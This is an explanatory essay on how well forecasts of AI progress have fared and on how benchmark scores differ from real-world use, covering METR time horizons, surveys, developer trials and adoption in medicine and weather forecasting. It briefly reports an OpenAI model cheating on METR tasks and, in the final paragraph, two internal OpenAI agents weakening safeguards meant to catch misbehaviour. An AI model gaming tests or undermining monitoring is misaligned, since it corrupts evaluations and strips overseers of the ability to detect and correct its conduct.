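A single row is weak evidence, because an event with a 20 per cent chance still happens one time in five. Across all four rows, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. But the four misses are not independent, because language models improved much faster after 2022 than most participants expected, and underestimating that progress would have led to a miss in every row.

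The superforecasters weren't sceptical about all technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The experts' forecast of $3.50 was further off. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants in both groups failed to beat a rule that assumed no change or a rule that extended the current trend. This is limited evidence for trend lines, because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which are easy to predict with either rule. The no-change rule would have ruled out the olympiad gold, and in 2022 there were hardly any AI results at the olympiad from which to extend a trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend line.

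### The survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI. They were very different from the tournament's participants. Most had worked or studied in AI for five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed their forecasts for the end of the year.

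| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, with skilled people at 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
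| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath forecast is impressive because the score had just jumped from 2 to 24 per cent when OpenAI announced its o3 model, and nobody could tell from one jump how steep the new trend would be.

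Some forecasters reasoned about the companies as well as the models, as STS would recommend, but this did not always help. Several thought developers would be reluctant to report high scores on Cybench, because a model that wins security contests might attract regulators. Companies reported the scores anyway, and the median forecast was 20 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters argued correctly that companies were working hard to do well on that test, but the median forecast was still 7 points too high.

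A company's decision could also cancel a question. The organisers had asked whether OpenAI's rating of its models' power to persuade people would rise from medium to high. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so nobody could score the answers. Its rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons did rise to high, which the median forecaster had thought only 30 per cent likely.

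The largest miss was on revenue, partly because the survey organisers gave an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better figure for the end of that year was $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. Actual revenue grew about 4.8-fold, so extending the past trend from the correct figure would still have given too low a forecast.

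### How fast was AI 2027?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI comes to automate its own development during 2027. The group based its dates partly on a *structural model*, which calculates progress from assumed causes instead of extending a past trend. The group's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026), concludes that the quantities in the scenario were moving at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

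Pace here means how far a quantity has moved as a share of how far it was predicted to move. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its market value reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

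The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule, so the group averaged by category to keep compute from dominating the result. Weighting each prediction equally would have given 75 per cent.

The group gave two scores for time horizons because its original graph contained an error. METR's horizons, measured here at 80 per cent success, grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph and 1.04 times the pace of the curve the model should have produced. Readers in 2025 saw the mistaken curve, so 0.66 is the fair score for the published forecast. The 1.04 is a better measure of the model itself, but it is generous because the group took its comparison curve from a central run among only those that reached a superhuman programmer in March 2027.

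### What Situational Awareness got wrong

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar forecast in June 2024. His essay *Situational Awareness* called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected models to outdo college graduates at much office work by 2025 or 2026. In 2026, GPT-5.4 scored about 83 per cent on GDPval, a test built from such work. He also expected companies to spend enormous sums on data centres, and they have spent even faster than he projected.

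Aschenbrenner was most clearly wrong about models that anyone can download. He expected them to fall behind as American companies guarded their best methods. By mid-2026, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only about three to six months behind the best closed models, and far cheaper. The very best models are still closed, but secrecy brings much less advantage if rivals catch up within half a year, which weakens his case for governments protecting AI models as state secrets.

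Revenue was also behind Aschenbrenner's schedule. He had sketched about $100 billion a year, while reports from spring 2026 put OpenAI at about $25 billion and Anthropic at about $20 billion. Revenue of this kind was still far above the AI Digest forecasts. Aschenbrenner's deadlines for AGI and for a government project to build it have not yet passed.

### One trend with three slopes

METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, has become the best-known trend line in AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it in March 2025, when the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

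Some forecasters thought progress might be much faster than the earlier trend. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was plausible because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The earlier trend, a seven-month doubling time, would have given about 1 hour 25 minutes, which was too low but closer than eight hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) acknowledged that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without any very large jump.

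In January 2026 METR replaced some tasks, added others, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models, but the recent trend became steeper. The last column below shows the revised horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, about 5.3 hours, extended for a year at each of the new rates.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
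|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 hours |

All three are simple trend lines through the same kind of data, but after only one year the steepest gives nearly five times the horizon of the shallowest. Anyone extending the trend has to decide when it began, which means judging whether something changed in 2023 or 2024.

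When Ajeya Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, the long-run trend implied a time horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster, and gave a 60 per cent chance of a result between about 15 and 40 hours. In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had completed 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) withdrew the forecast on 5 March as much too conservative and offered a new guess of over 100 hours by the end of the year.

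METR published its latest measurements, which include many longer tasks, on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low and her March guess looks too high. The comparison is rough because METR used new tasks, and a better model may be released in December. The result lies between the trend lines that start in 2023 and 2024, and is about twice the figure given by the line from 2019.

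These measurements suggest that time horizons have grown more slowly than *AI 2027* projected. In a typical run of its model with automation in 2027, the 80 per cent horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In November even the 50 per cent horizon, which is always longer for a given agent, was only about one week. On another measure the scenario may have been too slow. It projected that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which Mowshowitz reads as several months ahead of that schedule. The two figures are not directly comparable, however, because METR measured progress from all causes, not just the part due to AI's help.

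### Did progress really speed up?

A few lucky releases can make a trend look steeper, so a forecaster needs a way to tell a change of slope from noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for such a change by fitting eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and curves that bend upwards, to early results only and checking how well each predicts the following six months. It then adds the next model to the data and repeats the exercise.

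The test covered four measures of capability. On three of them, a single straight line predicted less well than two lines, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Capability jumped when reasoning models appeared in 2024, and these models have improved two to three times as fast since. Several upward-bending curves also predicted well, so the test supports an acceleration but doesn't show which curve to extend.

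The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on training models for these conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that showed faster progress mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

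That leaves open how far the steeper line applies to work that is harder to check. METR included some such work in its November tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because these are single results, they show how models performed in November but not how fast they are improving.

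### When the test runs out

Since at least January 2026, METR had been short of tasks that the best models fail. In May, it warned on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly based on information from Anthropic.

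The problem was worse with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because it cheated on some tasks, and METR had to decide how to count those attempts. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. A forecaster who had predicted 20 hours and one who had predicted 200 could each have cited one of these figures as support.

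Models saturated FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, even faster. The best model scored about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining problem in September 2026. The model scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

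Testers then have to build a harder benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and nobody had solved by August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in a form that a computer can check, without human help and for at most $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and four other models solved none.

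A forecaster using both tests in the autumn of 2026 would have had one score near 100 and another near zero, with no trend to extrapolate from either. The low score was also a poor guide to what a company could do with a bigger budget or human help, because the test allowed neither. The new test does correct for selective reporting. Companies announce the open problems their models solve but seldom the ones they fail on, whereas Adamczewski and Bloom report every attempt on a fixed list.

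### Why do experts still say 2050?

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters about a much broader milestone, AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

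Those dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. An expert who gave these answers would therefore put only a 40 per cent chance on AGI by 2050. The panel was also predicting when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after the system appears. This kind of question is easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers of its *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the panel, pointed out an error in how the post presented one.

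Panellists in the same survey were too cautious about METR's chart. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Extrapolating even METR's slow long-run doubling time would have given 3.7 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon at 80 per cent success by 2030, but the slow trend reaches it in August 2027.

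A panel that is several years late on one chart might still be right about 2050, because the chart covers software tasks with clear success criteria, while the definition covers the work of lawyers, managers and teachers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures for real work inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap could explain some of the years between the trend line and the panel's forecast, though horizons that double every 196 days would close it in less than three years.

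Forecasters' past accuracy offers little help in choosing between early and late dates for human-level machines. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions was almost unrelated to forecasters' views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks about as well as people who expected them later. Someone can expect high benchmark scores and still think they are weak evidence that human-level machines are near.

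Well-informed forecasters have also changed their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that three AI Futures Project researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier in 2026. Updating a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but a date that moves back and forth within two years needs a wide margin of error.

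### Which method missed in which direction?

The forecasts above came from personal judgement, trend lines and structural models. These methods overlap, since Cotra adjusted a trend by judgement and the AI Futures Project used judgement to set many of its model's inputs.

| Method | Forecasts that were too low | Forecasts that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | AI tests in the 2022 tournament; Cybench, OSWorld and revenue for 2025; Cotra's January median; the 2026 panel on time horizons | SWE-bench Verified and public concern for 2025; Greenblatt's eight hours |
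| Trend lines | The long-run line for time horizons; revenue growth of two- or threefold | The line for time horizons fitted from 2024 |
| Structural models | OpenAI's revenue in *AI 2027*, slightly | Most other measures in *AI 2027* for 2025 |

Forecasters underestimated progress most when they lacked recent data or did not use them. The 2022 participants had not seen ChatGPT. The AI Digest respondents had, and their forecasts were close on four of five benchmarks. Those who gave reasons often cited recent rates of improvement. This suggests that up-to-date trend data helped more than forecasting skill or expertise.

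Structural models have a shorter record, and *AI 2027* accounts for most of it. It usually predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred, but one scenario from one group is too little to show that such models generally do so. Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, also a structural model, put its median date around 2050 and assumed a rate of algorithmic progress that was far too slow. Mistakes in a structural model's inputs carry through to its forecasts, so whether those forecasts are too fast or too slow depends on who chose the inputs.

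Forecasters had trouble predicting adoption with all three methods. They had years of benchmark scores, but only a short record of AI companies' revenue and almost no record of public concern. They underestimated how much customers would pay and overestimated how much voters would care, neither of which can be inferred from a SWE-bench score.

### When a forecast is right for the wrong reason

Aschenbrenner expected compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow about threefold a year, so that effective compute would grow tenfold a year. Epoch AI's estimates for the two imply that effective compute grows 24- to 30-fold a year, while Patel and Han's small-scale experiments found efficiency gains of slightly under twofold a year. If either is right, he misjudged at least one input, although models reached roughly the abilities he expected by 2026. He may also have misjudged how much ability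 a given amount of effective compute produces, so that his errors partly cancelled out. His success in forecasting abilities is therefore only weak evidence that he was right about what caused them.

Forecasts can also be wrong even when the reasoning behind them is sound. Greenblatt was right that reinforcement learning would speed up progress on programming tasks, if Epoch's later analysis is correct, but he had considered a jump that did not happen. The forecasters whose predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified were too high gave reasons that Epoch's analyst also thought were right.

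Two possible explanations of the recent acceleration lead to different forecasts. One is that companies began to use reinforcement learning heavily only around 2024. It took up a small share of their compute then, so they could expand it many times over in a year. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as their total compute, and progress should slow down again. The other explanation is that AI now helps with research. If that is the main cause, as METR suspects it is at Anthropic, each generation of models should speed up work on the next, and progress should speed up further.

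Both explanations fit the growth in time horizons up to early 2026, and the latest figures don't show which is right. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days that METR had found for models since 2024, but METR has changed its tasks since then. A clearer test would be to run models from 2026 and 2027 on the same long tasks, and to ask the companies how much of their compute goes into reinforcement learning.

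## What do forecasts based on benchmarks miss about AI in use?

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about what the model will do for a hospital or a software company. A benchmark measures only the work its makers chose to include. People in a workplace also have to decide whether to trust the model, then rearrange their jobs around it.

### How benchmarks came to organise AI research

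Sociologists of science describe benchmarks as institutions, much as MacKenzie described technological trajectories. Somebody chooses the tasks, the scoring rule and the people the machine is compared with, and researchers who want grants and publications then work on whatever raises the score. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* calls such systems for judging research "central organizing institutions in science".

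Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace AI benchmarking to the American military. For decades ARPA, later DARPA, gave a few leading laboratories large grants with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results, so they relied partly on how nervous the presenters seemed. In 1985, when AI was out of favour, a manager named Allen Sears proposed a contest in speech recognition. Each team would run its program on recordings the program had not processed before, and DARPA would count the words it transcribed correctly. The winner would get the grant, but every team had to share its methods.

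The first contest, in 1987, matched a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical model from BBN Technologies. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly, and the next year the statistical approach won easily. Everyone knew the measure was crude, because it penalized mishearing "the" as much as mishearing "not". DARPA had chosen the problem and the measure, but the result surprised everybody involved.

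Similar contests spread to other fields, and a record score eventually became almost a requirement for publishing at the main conferences. Koch and Peterson argue that this prepared the way for deep learning, because accuracy was the main strength of very large networks. Earlier papers had often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so researchers got credit for methods that learned from little data. Later papers replaced those plots with tables of accuracy alone. Koch and Peterson argue that this led to a "monoculture" devoted to making networks bigger. They reason that if only record accuracy earns prestige, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods" (quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025).

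AlexNet fits this account only partly, because a contest of this kind let Hinton and his students show that an unfashionable method worked better. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* notes that researchers put the test data on the internet and competed on it for years, when statisticians would have locked it away, so benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

A benchmark trend partly reflects the effort people put into that benchmark, so a forecaster who extends the trend assumes that they will keep trying to raise the same score. The trend provides little evidence about qualities that nobody scores, such as whether a program's code is easy for the next person to change.

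### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Psychologists say a personality test has *construct validity* if it really measures personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language models, because "reasoning" can't be observed directly either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks. Different tests of mathematical reasoning should rank models in broadly the same order, and those rankings should match one another more closely than they match rankings from tests of something else. If a history quiz produced exactly the same ranking, the mathematics tests might be measuring general ability or the size of the model.

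Rankings can also be unreliable. *Position* (2026) cites research showing that the winner often depends on the choice of test set, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, argue that the process of assembling well-known datasets was often arbitrary. These problems matter most when two models have similar scores, and they cannot explain a rise as large as the one on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

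The larger risk is that people infer too much from a score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how scientists came to use benchmarks to support claims the tests were not designed for. A contest can show that one program transcribes speech better than another, but a score of 60 per cent does not mean a program could do 60 per cent of a stenographer's job.

### Did AI slow programmers down?

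In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers on large open-source projects that they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, most taking an hour or two, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI tools for. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent. Instead, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards, the developers still thought AI had cut the time by 20 per cent.

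METR (2025) found that AI slowed down experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, but suspected that this might not hold more widely. Many readers concluded that AI slows programmers down, but METR was much more confident that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18 per cent less time with AI, and the newcomers 4 per cent less, but both margins of error include zero. METR calls the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals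 study*, a participant in the earlier trial had already said that he held back important or daunting tasks.

In an invented example, a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI would save 10 per cent of the time on six of them and 80 per cent on the other four. If the developer submits only the six, the trial will measure a saving of 10 per cent, although the average across all ten is 38 per cent. Because of this kind of selection, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it cannot say by how much.

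Surveys avoid this problem but rely on self-assessment, which the first trial discredited. In May, METR (2026) reported that respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold by March 2025, when the first trial was under way, and twofold by March 2026. The survey asked about value, whereas the trial measured speed, and the respondents were different people. Still, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the trial.

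### Code that passed the test but not the review

At the time of the first trial, the best models could solve about half the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real faults from twelve popular projects. Epoch AI describes it as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs. A fix counts as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. In a real project, a *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the code, also has to accept it.

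In March 2026, METR (2026) reported a study in which four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models and 47 fixes by people that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a machine had written each fix. This time they accepted only 68 per cent of the human fixes. METR scored each model relative to that rate, so a model with 34 per cent of its fixes accepted would score 50.

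Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the automated tests. Some fixes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or did not solve the problem. On average, the models scored 24 points lower when maintainers judged their fixes than when the automated tests did.

The models had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise the code after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and it thinks better instructions would remove many of the faults. Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that they were written to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works. But when METR's maintainers reviewed failed fixes for 27 problems, they found a wrongly rejected fix for only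 one problem.

A forecaster needs to know whether the gap is growing. If scores rise by 20 points a year, a constant gap of 24 points delays a given level of usefulness by a little over a year. METR found that maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, which would mean a much longer delay. But when METR included only models that were the best at the time of their release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a very large margin of error. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap for current models is unknown.

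### How OpenAI's agents did on real research tasks

Companies can also measure success on the work their staff hand to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) did this for the company's own researchers in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without anybody stepping in completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

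The agents' success depended heavily on the type of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The overall average can therefore change even if the models don't. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were writing this code, the average would be 52 per cent. If researchers learned to hand over four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to 68 per cent. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate.

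These figures are far below what the benchmarks suggest. In METR's November measurements, the best agents had a time horizon of about a working week, but OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. Part of the difference comes from the strict standard, which counts any human help as failure. And real research tasks, like the maintainers' reviews, often lack a clear definition of success.

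Even so, the agents improved quickly. In October they did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. Taken at face value, this means the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. A forecaster using OpenAI's data instead of a benchmark would have started from a lower level but still expected rapid change.

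Another weakness of the data is that, according to The Rundown AI, earlier charts from OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50 per cent, although the true rate could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports that researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and METR's first trial is a good reason not to take the answer literally.

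### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI will change society slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, which requires people to change their habits, organisations and laws. Each stage has its own pace. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole building around electricity, and nearly forty years passed between the first power station and a clear effect on productivity.

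Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with a growing share of people employed to supervise it. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The persuasion forecast already looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not clearly against the donor's interests, so the result does not strictly refute the prediction. But it shows the risk of adding a claim about capabilities to an argument mainly about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that organisations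 change slowly even if AI becomes better than people at everything they listed.

### AI as a social technology

*AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares language models to markets and bureaucracies. All three turn a complicated world into summaries that people can act on, such as prices and census categories. Every summary leaves something out, and the omission usually helps some people and hurts others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good grain with bad until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, and farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how.

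Farrell and Shalizi argue that language models typically do worse on rare cases because their training favours good average performance. A model may therefore summarise ten thousand public comments well but miss the one that raises a new problem. They also doubt that AI could replace officials who have to weigh goals that can't be measured on the same scale, such as wartime production and civilian needs.

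They say they are not trying to predict the future. Their one "hesitant bet" is that a bureaucracy using language models will be harder to control than its supporters hope or its critics fear. They give no date or test for this bet. Their own argument suggests that a test would be difficult, because if nobody can measure how well officials balance such goals, nobody can show that a machine does it worse.

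The essay is more useful as a warning to people who act on forecasts. Shortly after Donald Trump's second election, one of its two authors asked somebody close to DOGE, the government's cost-cutting project, whether dismissing many experts would harm national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026. Even if AGI had arrived by then, each agency would have needed to buy the system, approve it for classified material and find out where it failed.

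### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. His advice combined a forecast about reading images with one about employment, and the two have turned out quite differently.

A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women provides some of the best evidence on using AI to read medical images. Normally two radiologists examine each mammogram. In the trial, software rated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas, and usually only the high-risk scans went to two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and produced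 no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common, but that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, radiologists had 44 per cent fewer scans to read.

Ten years after Hinton's remark, AI with a radiologist did better at this task than two radiologists. His forecast was about AI alone, which the trial did not test. He was clearly wrong about employment. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, and Hinton told the paper he had spoken too broadly.

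Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. If a radiologist spends a fifth of the week on mammograms, cutting that reading by 44 per cent frees about 9 per cent of the week, which a busy hospital can easily fill. A forecaster would have needed to know how radiologists divide their time, how much demand there is for scans, and who is legally responsible for a missed tumour, none of which is measured by a score for image recognition.

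### Why weather forecasters adopted AI quickly

Mistakes in hurricane forecasting are also dangerous, yet forecasters adopted AI quickly. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as older models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that by early September it had predicted the paths of the season's storms better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent at five days. It predicted the storms' strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

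Two features of the work probably explain the speed of adoption. Meteorologists already compared several computer models before issuing a forecast, so they could add another without reorganising their work. They also find out within days how far each model missed, and the public cares about that error. The test is therefore nearly the same as the job, whereas in programming a fix can pass the tests and still be unwelcome.

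Hurricanes are also a hard case for Farrell and Shalizi's view of rare events, because severe storms are uncommon in any weather record, yet DeepMind's model forecasts them well. This may be because they follow the same physics as the many storms in its training data. A new kind of complaint to a government office may have no similar precedent in a model's training data.

### Is AI visible in the US economy?

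In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was near the bottom of its range over the past two years. The economy as a whole grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, and Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes part of the latest upward revision to the AI construction boom. Spending on data centres counts towards growth as soon as it happens, whether or not the AI later proves useful.

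Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly stopped hiring rather than laying people off. According to the report, AI is a possible cause.

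The timing suggests that AI was not the only cause. The decline began five months after the release of ChatGPT, when no AI agent could do a day's office work. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic could explain its start, though AI may have become more important since. The estimate of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

Slow productivity growth does not rule out an effect on jobs. American employers have about 160 million people on their payrolls, so the missing 1.5 million employees are slightly under 1 per cent. If AI did all the work they would have done, output per worker would have risen by about 1 per cent since the spring of 2023, or less than 0.3 points a year. Normal swings in productivity would hide a rise that small. The figures so far fit both Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change and a forecast of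 rapid change that has only just begun.

### Why laboratories can adopt AI faster

Narayanan and Kapoor's own stages show why slow adoption is weak evidence about capability. Electric motors worked well during the decades when factories made poor use of them, so anyone who judged the motor by productivity statistics would have underestimated it.

AI companies can also skip much of the delay when they use AI for their own research. The Rundown AI notes that they can use a new model before outsiders get access to it. They need no approval from a medical regulator and no contract with a supplier. The people who use the tool work beside those who build it, so they can get faults fixed quickly, and many mistakes result only in a failed experiment. By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and EconoTimes puts the figure for the heaviest tenth at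 $23,000 or more. At Anthropic, The Rundown AI reports, Claude led 26 per cent of research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that figure.

Some obstacles remain even there. OpenAI published a collection of AI-generated mathematics on 6 October. The next day it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a wrong sign. That month it also disclosed that two of its internal agents had weakened the safeguards meant to catch misbehaviour. Staff have to check what the agents produce and watch what they do, and both take longer as the agents do more.

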